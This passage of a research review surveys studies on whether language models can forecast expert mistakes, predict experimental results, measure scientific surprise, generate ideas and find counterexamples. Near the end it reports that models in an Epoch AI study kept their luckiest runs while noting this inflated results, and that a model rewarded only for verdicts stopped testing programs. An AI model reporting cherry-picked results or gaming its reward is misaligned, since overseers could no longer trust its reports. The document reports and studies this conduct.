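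When told to answer as someone with the relevant misconception, Claude Opus 5 chose the matching wrong answer 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 95%. Specialised coding models did worse. Qwen3-coder chose the matching answer only 45% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the general Qwen3 model of the same size. Qwen3-coder sometimes began to reason like a beginner but then switched to solving the problem properly.

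These scores are for simulation, which is easier than forecasting because the prompt states the misconception. Half the questions were true-or-false, and on those any wrong answer counted as the right kind of mistake. Claude Fable 5 wrote the questions, and no students answered them. Still, the result suggests that the best models can now set aside what they know when given precise instructions. To forecast errors, they would still have to work out which mistaken idea a particular group will have about a new problem.

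Training on real errors might help with that, but it would take a lot of data that researchers rarely collect. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught three small models to make algebra mistakes, such as expanding 3(x + 2) to 3x + 2. A model that learned a single misconception began to make errors on problems where the misconception didn't apply. Mixing in correct solutions, in some cases only a quarter as many as the faulty ones, largely fixed this. Models that learned ten misconceptions together didn't have this problem, and their accuracy at solving equations correctly rose from 93% to 98%.

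Both kinds of training worked only when the examples included the steps of the faulty solution. Models trained on final answers alone reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, however many examples they saw. The number of examples also mattered. With 80 examples per misconception, the models learned only one of the ten reliably.

Such data are even scarcer for experts. Singh's notes contain the professors' reasoning, but only for twenty people and essentially one problem. A model would have to generalise from very few cases, or infer what experts will think from what they have been taught.

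### Expecting people to be rational

Models may also forecast badly because they overestimate how well people reason. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. For example, someone might choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so a person who maximised the average payoff would take it, but many people prefer a sure gain.

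When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices that maximise the average payoff, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with those payoff-maximising choices. The predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with what people chose, but they made people look far too consistent. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o made less rational predictions, which were closer to the human participants' actual choices.

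People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second experiment, models inferred what someone wanted from their choices, and GPT-4o's inferences closely matched those of human participants (a correlation of 0.97). Both sets of inferences were consistent with assuming that the person had chosen rationally. A model that has learned how people describe one another may therefore have learned this assumption too.

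These models are more than two years old, and later studies have mostly looked at how models themselves choose. In a working paper, Bini and Jin (2026) find that advanced models often give rational answers to questions about beliefs, but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, report that context shifts models' choices between products much as it shifts people's, but apparently through different mechanisms. Neither result shows how well current models predict people's choices.

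Assuming rationality would be especially harmful in forecasts about experts. A model could reasonably predict that a physics professor will notice a conserved quantity, and it would be right on most problems, but the interesting problems are the ones where the professor misses it.

### The missing experiment

Nearly all of this work concerns students or lay people. Nathan and Koedinger recorded a mistake that experts share, but they didn't ask anyone to forecast it. None of the studies above asked a model to predict which problems professors would get wrong or what mistakes they would make.

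Such an experiment could use the wheel problem. A model would receive the problem and be told that the respondents are physics professors who have taught introductory mechanics and have one minute to answer without writing anything down. It would then give a probability for each answer a professor might choose: more friction raises the final speed, lowers it, has no effect on it, or the professor can't say. In half of the trials, the model would also see the correct answer and its proof. If its forecasts were equally poor with and without the proof, its errors would come from its understanding of how professors answer rather than its understanding of physics.

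The Brier score is a standard way to score such forecasts. For each professor, we take the probability the model gave to each possible answer, subtract 1 for the answer the professor chose and 0 for the others, square the differences and add them up. We then average over the professors. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst scores 2.

Singh's professors had far more than a minute, but their answers can show how the scoring works. Some possible forecasts would have scored as follows:

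| Forecast | Higher | Lower | No effect | Can't say | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors will get it right | 5% | 5% | 85% | 5% | 1.63 |
| Professors will say "lower" | 5% | 85% | 5% | 5% | 1.07 |
| Every answer is equally likely | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Professors will think friction matters, one way or the other | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0.69 |
| The actual shares | 40% | 35% | 0% | 25% | 0.66 |

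A model that predicted that professors would be right would score very badly on the wheel problem. But even forecasting the exact share of professors who gave each answer would score only 0.09 better than assigning equal probabilities. Problems on which experts agree on one wrong answer, as Bell's colleagues did about the thread, would better test whether a model can predict experts' errors. If 16 of 20 professors gave the same wrong answer and the others split evenly between two alternatives, forecasting those shares would score 0.34, while equal probabilities would still score 0.75.

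The bullet problem, which the professors found easy, would be a good control. A model that could predict professors' intuition would make very different forecasts for the two problems, while one that relied only on the physics might make similar ones.

Singh published her results long ago, so a model might remember them. Testing whether it can forecast errors would require new problems, or at least less familiar ones. For example, two identical discs turn freely on fixed, parallel axles. One spins at 30 radians per second and the other is at rest, and someone presses their rims together until they stop slipping. Friction slows the first disc by as much as it speeds up the second, so both end up turning at 15 radians per second, in opposite directions, however rough the rims are. A professor who remembers the solution to the wheel problem can't reuse it here, because the axles exert forces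 on the discs and their total angular momentum is not conserved. The model would have to predict whether professors would get this problem wrong.

A workable version might use 40 problems, half of them ordinary, and 20 professors for each. With 20 answers, the measured share of professors who get a problem wrong could be off by as much as 22 percentage points, so the results would be more reliable for the whole set than for any single problem. The researchers would also ask other physicists to predict their colleagues' answers, because a model that forecasts no better than they do would add little to what a department can already do.

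## Predicting research results and measuring surprise

Few researchers have recorded what experts expect on problems like the wheel, but several have recorded their predictions for new experiments. Models can be given the same questions, which lets researchers compare them with the experts and look for cases where the models were right and the experts wrong. Other researchers measure how much a result surprises a model without consulting experts, hoping that it would surprise experts too.

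### Experts and models on 405 experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions that each describe an experiment in physics, chemistry or biology and ask what happened. The experiments come only from papers published after March 2025, to keep the results out of the models' training data. One question asks how quickly hydrogen peroxide breaks down over three copper catalysts. At 0°C, it at first broke down more slowly with one of the catalysts than with none. A chemist could not have deduced this from a constraint argument, and the answers in SciPredict rest on measurements rather than proofs.

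Fifteen models answered the questions without web search. So did a separate group of scientists, about three quarters of them with doctorates, who worked on questions matched to their fields. The models got between 14% and 26% right and the scientists about 20%. The table shows the scientists and two of the best models, without any extra background information:

| Format | Questions | Scientists | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
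|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 162 | 26.5% | 36.2% | 33.5% |
| Free answer | 131 | 22.1% | 22.4% | 17.8% |
| Number | 112 | 8.9% | 12.8% | 14.0% |
| All | 405 | 20.2% | 25.3% | 23.0% |

The multiple-choice questions had three or four options, so the scientists did about as well as someone guessing. This suggests the questions were hard, not that the scientists shared a wrong intuition. If they had shared one, they would have favored particular wrong options and scored below chance.

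The marking was also strict. A free-form answer had to cover every point on a list, and a numerical answer had to fall within a set range, such as 7.2 to 8.8 decibels for the drift of an optical device. An expert could therefore have the right idea about an experiment and still get no credit.

### Knowing which predictions to trust

The scientists and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The scientists' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to predict to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

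This is a serious weakness in a model meant to warn experts about their mistakes. Suppose a model and an expert disagree on 100 such questions, and the model is right on 25, the expert on 20 and neither on 55. If the model's ratings were informative, the expert could take the 25 seriously and ignore the rest. Without informative ratings, the expert can't tell those 25 from the 75 on which the model is wrong.

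The scientists' own ratings, by contrast, predicted their errors well. This seems to conflict with Kahneman and Klein's view that people cannot feel which of their intuitions are faulty. But a low rating may only mean that a scientist had nothing to base a prediction on. The failures that matter most here are those in which experts think a result is predictable and predict it wrongly. There can't have been many of these. The scientists answered 82 questions correctly in total, and 80% of their answers to top-rated questions were correct, so they can have given the top rating to at most about 102 questions and been wrong on about 20 of them.

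The contrast between scientists and models is probably smaller than it looks. Sehwag and colleagues print a sample answer in which a physicist cites figures from earlier papers, including results from an earlier run of the same detector. Someone who can look up a similar measurement will know when they have found one.

The models' confidence ratings carried some information. Claude Opus 4.5 gave lower ratings on the numerical questions, which it found harder to predict. Its confidence on those averaged 2.2 out of 5 and it got 14% right, compared with about 3.8 out of 5 and 26.5% right on the others.

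Models can also be underconfident. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that models judged claims better than chance when given evidence, but stated probabilities that were systematically too cautious. Further training with a score that rewards honest probabilities improved both their calibration and their ability to tell true claims from false ones, while rescaling their stated probabilities improved only calibration. Poor calibration therefore seems to depend partly on training, and newer models may not have the same weakness.

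### Were the models right where the experts were wrong?

Sehwag and colleagues do not compare the scientists' and models' answers question by question. But Gemini 3 Pro got about 102 questions right and the scientists 82, so the model must have been right on at least 20 that the scientists got wrong. If the model's successes were independent of the scientists', that number would be about 81.

Neither number would mean much, because luck alone produces such cases. Someone who guessed on all 162 four-option questions would get about 40 right. The scientists were wrong on nearly three quarters of these questions, so about 30 of the lucky guesses would be on questions that a scientist had answered incorrectly.

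The scores also imply that only one scientist answered each question, since every published percentage corresponds to a whole number of questions. One person's wrong answer can't show that most experts in the field would make the same mistake.

The limited evidence suggests that models and scientists tend to succeed on the same questions. The models were more accurate on questions that the scientists had rated as predictable. The models' own ratings did not identify those questions, so the scientists' ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy.

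Models were also poor at working out which facts mattered. Background information chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about three percentage points on average, but background the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it.

### Other comparisons with forecasters

Models did much better on an earlier BrainBench, unrelated to Tang's test of the same name. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo and colleagues gave models and neuroscientists two versions of a research abstract, one real and one with altered results. On average, the models picked the real one 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. The models were also more accurate when they were more confident.

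One reason for the difference from SciPredict is that choosing between two abstracts is much easier than predicting a result from scratch. Another is that Luo and colleagues measured confidence using the probabilities a model assigned to the words of each abstract, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence. Word probabilities may contain information about a model's reliability that its stated confidence does not.

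BrainBench also gives better evidence about whether models and experts make the same mistakes. An abstract's difficulty for models was only weakly correlated with its difficulty for neuroscientists. The models must therefore have been right on many abstracts that experts got wrong, though the test did not ask them to predict which abstracts experts would get wrong.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond under each condition, and the researchers calculated the predicted effects from its answers. These predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. In an earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted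 and real effects.

On a second set of 15 very large studies, with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. GPT-4 overestimated the size of effects. Similar overall accuracy does not show whether GPT-4 and the experts were wrong about the same effects. If they were, the experts could not have used GPT-4's predictions to spot their own errors.

The most recent comparison covers machine learning but had no human forecasters. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had language models propose 288 changes to working programs, such as averaging two models' predictions instead of using one model's. Five language models then predicted how each change would affect the program's score. The table covers the 269 changes that gave usable results. R² measures how closely the predictions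 follow the outcomes, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect straight line. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Right direction | R² | Average predicted change per unit of actual change | Average actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
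| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes, because the figures in the fourth column are below 1. But any imperfect forecaster would produce figures below 1. The largest changes are partly due to factors nobody could have predicted, so even the best possible predictions for them will be too small on average.

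Someone using the predictions needs to know the reverse, which is how large the actual change is on average when a model predicts a given size. Dividing R² by the figure in the fourth column gives the answer. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 10 units, the actual change was about 8 on average. The models' predictions were somewhat too large, as GPT-4's were in social science.

The figures for direction may also overstate the models' ability, because half of the changes came from prompts that asked for a plausible idea that would make the score worse, and many of these may have been easy to recognise. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. For Claude Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 on detecting abusive comments but only 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. A researcher who knew only its average accuracy would not know how far to trust it on a new task.

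### Perplexity

Instead of asking a model for a prediction, researchers can measure how improbable it finds a text. Perplexity is the standard measure. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it. If the probabilities for a text of N words are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model gave the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product would be 1/64 and the perplexity would be about 2.8. This is the same perplexity as if each word were chosen from about 2.8 equally likely words. A text has a higher perplexity when the model gives its words lower probabilities.

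In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) used five openly available models to calculate the perplexity of the abstracts of more than two million papers. They included only papers published after each model's training data ended. Papers on lists of the year's breakthroughs had a higher average perplexity than others. A panel of 11 scientists also nominated papers they found surprising or unsurprising, and the surprising ones had a higher average perplexity.

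Zhang and Evans tested whether high perplexity reflects unusual writing by replacing words in the abstracts with synonyms. Perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation, so wording is unlikely to explain most of the differences. But an abstract can also have high perplexity because its subject is rare or because it combines two fields, even if specialists would expect its result.

The models ranked the papers very similarly, with correlations of at least 0.93. The measure is therefore stable, but it may not require much scientific understanding. One of the models had only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), far too few to follow most of the research.

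Perplexity is also more useful for describing large groups of papers than for judging a single one. Among 8,005 conference papers, its correlation with reviewers' average ratings was positive but as low as 0.03 for some models, which is too weak to judge an individual paper by. Papers with high perplexity tended to divide reviewers, and they were unusually common among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work. High perplexity is therefore no evidence that a surprising claim is true. In the humanities, by contrast, the least surprising work was the most celebrated.

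Most importantly for finding expert errors, someone can calculate an abstract's perplexity only after it has been written, when the researchers have already found the result. A model could write abstracts reporting imaginary results, but most of the improbable results would be improbable because they were false.

### Bayesian surprise

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that looks for new results in datasets from fields such as biology and economics, without being given a question to answer. The system proposes a hypothesis, tests it by writing and running a program, and uses the result to choose what to try next. It favours lines of enquiry that have already produced surprises, but still tries some new ones.

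To measure surprise, the system asks a language model many times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the test result and then with it. The answers vary because the model generates its text partly at random. The system treats the share of "true" answers as a sign of how strongly the model believes the hypothesis. It describes each belief by a Beta distribution, which expresses uncertainty about a proportion. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b). If the model answers "true" k₁ times out of n before seeing the result and k₂ times out of n afterwards, the two distributions are

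- before: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)
- after: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + (n − k₁) + (n − k₂)).

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of belief before a result, p(θ), and the distribution after it, q(θ). The divergence is the average of ln[q(θ)/p(θ)], weighted by q(θ), and is zero if the belief has not changed.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a spinning wheel rolls away faster on a rougher floor, and measurements of many wheels show no such effect. The model might answer "true" 8 times out of 10 before seeing the measurements and 0 times out of 10 afterwards (these counts are invented). The first distribution is then Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75, and the second is Beta(9, 13), with a mean of 0.41. The divergence is about 3.16.

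AutoDiscovery flags a result only if the mean reaches or crosses 0.5, so that the model no longer leans the same way. This rule has an odd effect, as two more invented cases show:

| "True" before | "True" after | Mean before | Mean after | Divergence | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 3.16 | Yes |
| 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.28 | No |
| 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Yes |

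In the second case, the model's answers change from mostly accepting a hypothesis to rejecting it, but the system does not flag the result because the second distribution still includes the first ten answers, which keep the mean above 0.5. In the third case, the model's first answers averaged close to 0.5, so a much smaller change counts as a surprise. A search with this rule will tend to overlook results that weaken a strong belief without overturning it completely.

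### How often people were surprised too

Agarwal and colleagues compared the model's surprise with that of people with master's degrees or doctorates in science and engineering. Three judges assessed each of 1,620 hypotheses, which came from searches that used four different measures of what was worth pursuing. When the search used Bayesian surprise, 67% of the results also surprised the judges, compared with only 11% when it used the model's answer to a direct question about whether the hypothesis was surprising.

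This large difference may be because hypotheses that sound surprising are often false, and few people are surprised when a test confirms that. Bayesian surprise depends on what the test shows. Someone looking for surprising results should therefore compare a model's estimates of how likely a hypothesis is before and after it is given the evidence, rather than ask it whether the idea is surprising.

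The 67% is limited evidence about experts because many of the judges were not specialists in the subject of the hypothesis. Among judges very familiar with the subject, the figure was 62%. The comparison was also only between search methods, so it does not show how often a randomly chosen hypothesis would have surprised the judges, or how many surprises the model missed that people would have noticed.

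A flagged result also doesn't show that an earlier belief was false. More of the surprises came from hypotheses that the model had believed but the data failed to support. A dataset can fail to support a true hypothesis because it is too small or measures the wrong thing. Two annotators judged about 98% of a sample of the experiments to be valid, but this meant only that the available data could test the hypothesis, not that the test was conclusive.

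### Surprises that earlier results implied

In 2026 some of the same researchers corrected a fault in the method. AutoDiscovery compared each result with what the model had believed before the search began, without accounting for what the search had already found. Suppose the system finds that friction has no effect on the final speed of a solid disc, and then finds the same for a hoop. The second result may count as a new surprise, although anyone who had seen the first would expect it.

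In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed specialists some of the system's hypotheses, each with the five most similar ones it had tested earlier. The specialists judged that the earlier discoveries substantially implied 29.5% of the surprising hypotheses in neuroscience (13 of 44) and 25% in social science (8 of 32). With so few hypotheses, either percentage could be off by about 15 points.

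The researchers then gave the belief model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking what it believed. This produced a net reduction in surprises of about 37.5%. 53.5% of the original surprises disappeared, but new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared, presumably because some of the earlier findings led the model to expect the wrong result. Whether a result counts as surprising depends heavily on which earlier findings the model is given.

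An improved search avoided hypotheses that earlier findings already implied and looked for ones unlike those it had tested. It found about 31% more results that were still surprising after the model took the earlier findings into account. The new version also drops the rule about crossing 0.5 and counts any change of at least 0.3 in the average answer, which would include all three invented cases above.

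The two studies used different hypotheses and asked different questions, so the correction doesn't mean that the 67% figure should be reduced by a quarter or more. But if the first group of judges saw each result without the earlier ones, they may have been surprised by results that a specialist following the whole search would have expected.

### Can a model's surprise stand in for an expert's?

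A model's surprise is a good substitute for experts' surprise only if the model predicts what experts would predict. This condition can fail in two ways. First, the model may lack some of the experts' knowledge, so that routine facts in a specialised field register as surprising. Experts can easily discard these false alarms, though checking them takes time.

The problem is worse with a more knowledgeable model, which may give no warning at all. If a model can derive the correct answer to the wheel problem, it will reject the hypothesis about rough floors before it is given any measurements, so the measurements won't change its belief and its Bayesian surprise will be close to zero. One of Singh's professors, by contrast, found the same result very counterintuitive. This failure is especially likely with constraint arguments, which let a good solver reach the answer without any data.

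The better a model is at solving such problems, the less we can learn about experts from its surprise. The 67% came from a system running on GPT-4o, a fairly old model, and a newer model might agree with people less often. Models have similar trouble judging which questions students find difficult.

BrainBench gives reason to doubt that perplexity avoids the problem in general. The argument for perplexity is that it reflects what people have written and not what a model can work out, so if most textbooks contained the same mistake, a model trained on them should assign the mistake a higher probability than the truth. In BrainBench, however, word probabilities favoured the real results much more often than neuroscientists did, and the models and the neuroscientists had trouble with different abstracts, so perplexity was a better guide to the truth than to what experts believed.

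Researchers could instead compare a model's immediate answer with its answer after reasoning. Where the two differ, the problem has a wrong answer that tempts the model and might also tempt experts. But models' immediate answers often differ from people's, as the altered riddles and Tang's trivial questions showed, so researchers would need to test this method, too, against experts' recorded answers.

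A model's surprise may still be useful for narrowing down a long list of results, and surprise is one of the usual criteria for creativity. But any test of how well the model's surprise identifies experts' mistakes would have to include results that did not surprise the model, because some of those might surprise the experts most.

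## Creativity tests and the making of new cases

Noticing that a finished result would surprise experts is easier than producing such a result. In *The Creative Mind*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She also distinguishes ideas that are new only to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A new counterintuitive result must meet her three criteria and also be true.

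### What creativity tests leave out

Psychologists wrote the usual creativity tests for people, and these tests mostly measure newness. In the alternative uses test, a person lists unusual uses for an object such as a brick and scores points for answers that few others give. In the divergent association test, the person names ten nouns that are as different in meaning as possible, and a program calculates how far apart their meanings are. Some scorers also rate how clever or useful an answer is, which partly measures surprise and value. But a list of nouns can't be false, so a model can do well on such a test without checking a claim.

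Ratings of research ideas come closer. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) invited the scientists who had written 121,640 recent preprints to judge ideas that language models had derived from their own papers. The 6,749 who replied rated each idea's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, among other things. They preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued probability above novelty. A correct idea that contradicts experts' intuition would get a low rating for probability, so selecting ideas by these ratings would tend to exclude the cases where expert intuition fails.

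Anthropic's AI Safety Taste Evaluation has a similar limit. It scores models by how often they agree with researchers' choices between pairs of research proposals, so a model that found a flaw the researchers had all missed would score lower.

Evans also found that no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that something has no effect), although people did so more freely. The answer to the wheel problem is an example, since friction has no effect on the final speed. Many constraint arguments similarly show that some quantity stays fixed whatever the details. A model that seldom considers "no effect" would miss many problems in which experts wrongly expect an effect. Asking for null hypotheses directly may be an easy fix.

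### Research ideas before and after the experiments

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote research ideas and reviewed their colleagues' ideas and a model's, without knowing who had written which. They rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

A rating of an idea that nobody has tried is partly a guess about what would happen. In a follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the human ones, which they assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 reviewers, who again did not know where the ideas came from, scored the projects from 1 to 10:

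| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On all four measures, the model's ideas scored higher than the human ones before the experiments but lower afterwards. With only 43 projects, the later differences could be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that the model's ideas lost more ground, because their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure.

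Selection probably explains part of the drop, because when a system picks the best-looking ideas from thousands, some will be worse than they look. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

Effectiveness is the score that comes closest to showing whether the first reviewers were right, since they had to predict whether each method would work. They expected the model's ideas to work better than the human ones, and the experiments did not support this. The experts therefore made a shared mistake, but it was about ideas a model had written, and nobody had forecast it. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so newer models might produce ideas that hold up better when tested.

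### Counterexamples to plausible claims

Counterexamples are much easier to check than research ideas. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a set of 324 faulty programs from the programming competition site Codeforces. The researchers gave priority to programs that had passed all the organisers' tests before another competitor broke them. For each program, a model had to produce a permitted input that made the program give a wrong answer. Running the same input through a correct program showed whether the model had succeeded.

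The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke about 9% of the programs, although its competition rating implied it could solve about 48% of the problems itself. Seeing a correct solution hardly helped. To break a program, a model has to work out what the programmer overlooked, and a correct solution doesn't reveal that. Sinha and colleagues had removed the programs that random inputs could break, so the 9% applies to the subtler mistakes.

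Models have since become much better at this. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1,046 programs from another competition site, all of which had passed the standard tests before a user broke them. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67% of them without running any code, and the best model broke 77%. The programs differ from those in REFUTE, but the increase is so large that most of it probably comes from better models.

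All 1,046 programs were faulty, so a model was not penalized for treating every program as faulty. Deng and colleagues therefore built a second test, USACO-Judge, in which a third of the 900 programs are correct. On the harder problems in this test, Claude Opus 4.8 judged 82% of the programs correctly and the best model judged 91% correctly. Calling every program faulty would have scored 67%.

About 85% of the programs in their training data were faulty, so suspicion alone was usually rewarded. When a small model was rewarded only for judging programs correctly, it almost stopped testing them, and its accuracy on separate programs stayed below 60%. Deng and colleagues then tied most of the reward to producing a working counterexample, and the share of faulty programs for which the model found one rose from 41% to 63%. In two cases, a counterexample exposed a fault in a program that had passed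 the official tests. These cases come close to finding where experts fail, because the people who wrote the tests had also missed the fault.

A model trained to find experts' mistakes could learn the same shortcut unless it also had to supply a proof.

In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) automatically produce plausible false mathematical claims by removing a condition from a proven theorem. For example, if a and b are positive and a < b, then a² < b². Without the word "positive", the claim is false in some cases, such as when a = −2 and b = 1. Any counterexample must violate the missing condition, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. This narrows the search, and Li and colleagues reward a model for proving that its example violates the condition even if it can't complete the rest of the proof. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verifies the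 result.

The method produced about 575,000 candidate problems. Some have no counterexample, because the removed condition was unnecessary. Most of the others probably wouldn't fool a mathematician. But some errors do come from overlooking a missing condition, such as GPT-5.6-Sol's mistake about the exploding shell, whose fragments did not have to land together.

### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

A counterexample shows that a claim is false but not what is true instead. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the correct law in each of 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics. The model places particles in a world, chooses their starting speeds and charges, and receives slightly noisy measurements of their paths. After several rounds of experiments, it submits a program that predicts motion and an explanation in words. It passes if the program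 predicts new paths accurately and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1 when another model compares it with an expert's description.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed half of the worlds when it had five attempts at each and needed only one to succeed, and 26% when it had a single attempt. GPT-5.5 passed 36% with five attempts and 22% with one. None of the other nine models passed more than about 9%.

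The worlds that even the best two failed to figure out had hidden structure, such as three kinds of particle that affect one another differently, invisible matter, or an extra dimension. In such a world, an agent can often improve its predictions by adjusting a formula that contains only what it can see, and so never discover what is missing. Astronomers have also had to choose between changing a formula and proposing something unseen. They explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and found Neptune. They tried the same for Mercury, but the law of gravity needed changing instead.

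The two models failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions overall, but its explanations improved little after the fourth round, and most of its failures came from never considering the right kind of law. Wiemann and colleagues think it settled on a law early and then refined the numbers. Claude Opus 4.7's failures had more varied causes, including poorly chosen experiments. In one case, an agent took measurements at too few points in time to notice that a force was changing.

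DiscoverPhysics also cites an analysis of AI agents in eight scientific fields, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of their reasoning records and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. Its own tasks may even make revision easier than it is in real research, because the instructions warn the agent that the laws may differ from ours, whereas researchers get no warning about which of their assumptions is false.

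### Two tests of research judgement

Two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about how good models are at machine learning research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended tasks, a model described each experiment, a fixed coding agent ran it, and the model decided what to try next, with up to 40 hours on one powerful processor. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score.

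Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a much less successful attempt by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a way to improve a trained language model. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent technique, unknown to both, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of that technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

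Much of the difference comes from what the tasks required. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the final submissions with the published literature, and it found no truly new component in any of them. The experts' submissions had none either: 72% combined known components and 20% only tuned a known recipe. A model could therefore beat the experts in TasteVal without inventing anything, while Epoch AI's task required an invention that was at least new to the model.

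The human standards also differed. TasteVal used the best of a few attempts by experts with 40 hours of computing time. Epoch AI used a published technique, and researchers mostly publish techniques that worked, so many experts trying to invent a training method would also fail to match it.

A third difference is that TasteVal provided a quick and reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks with easily verified answers cover only a narrow part of research.

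Epoch AI's two models were also older than Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models that probably knew the technique from their training data did better but still fell short of the original result, so some of the difficulty was in making the method work rather than thinking of it.

Models in both TasteVal and Epoch AI's study failed to account properly for random variation between runs. In TasteVal, the people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In Epoch AI's study, both models repeated nearly identical runs and kept the luckiest scores, although they noted in their reasoning that this inflated the results. A lucky run can look like a surprising discovery, so a model that reports its best run will report many discoveries that aren't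 real.

Choosing a question is harder to test, and TasteVal doesn't cover it. Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

### From a candidate to a tested case

None of these tests asked experts to solve a counterintuitive problem written by a model. A model wrote Yeltekin's questions about Python, but no students answered them. A full test of whether models can find where expert intuition predictably fails would involve generating a problem, verifying its answer, searching for earlier publications of it, and trying it on experts.

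We can generate a candidate by removing a condition from Singh's wheel problem, as Li and colleagues do with theorems. Suppose the disc lands on a slope instead of a level floor, spinning in the direction that drives it downhill. Does friction still make no difference to its speed when it starts to roll?

The answer can be verified in the same way as before. On a slope of angle θ, gravity exerts a torque of mgr sin θ about the landing point, so the disc gains angular momentum for as long as it slips. It slips for longer on a smoother slope and therefore gains more. For a solid disc, the speed when rolling begins is

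v = rω₀ (sin θ + μ cos θ) / (sin θ + 3μ cos θ).

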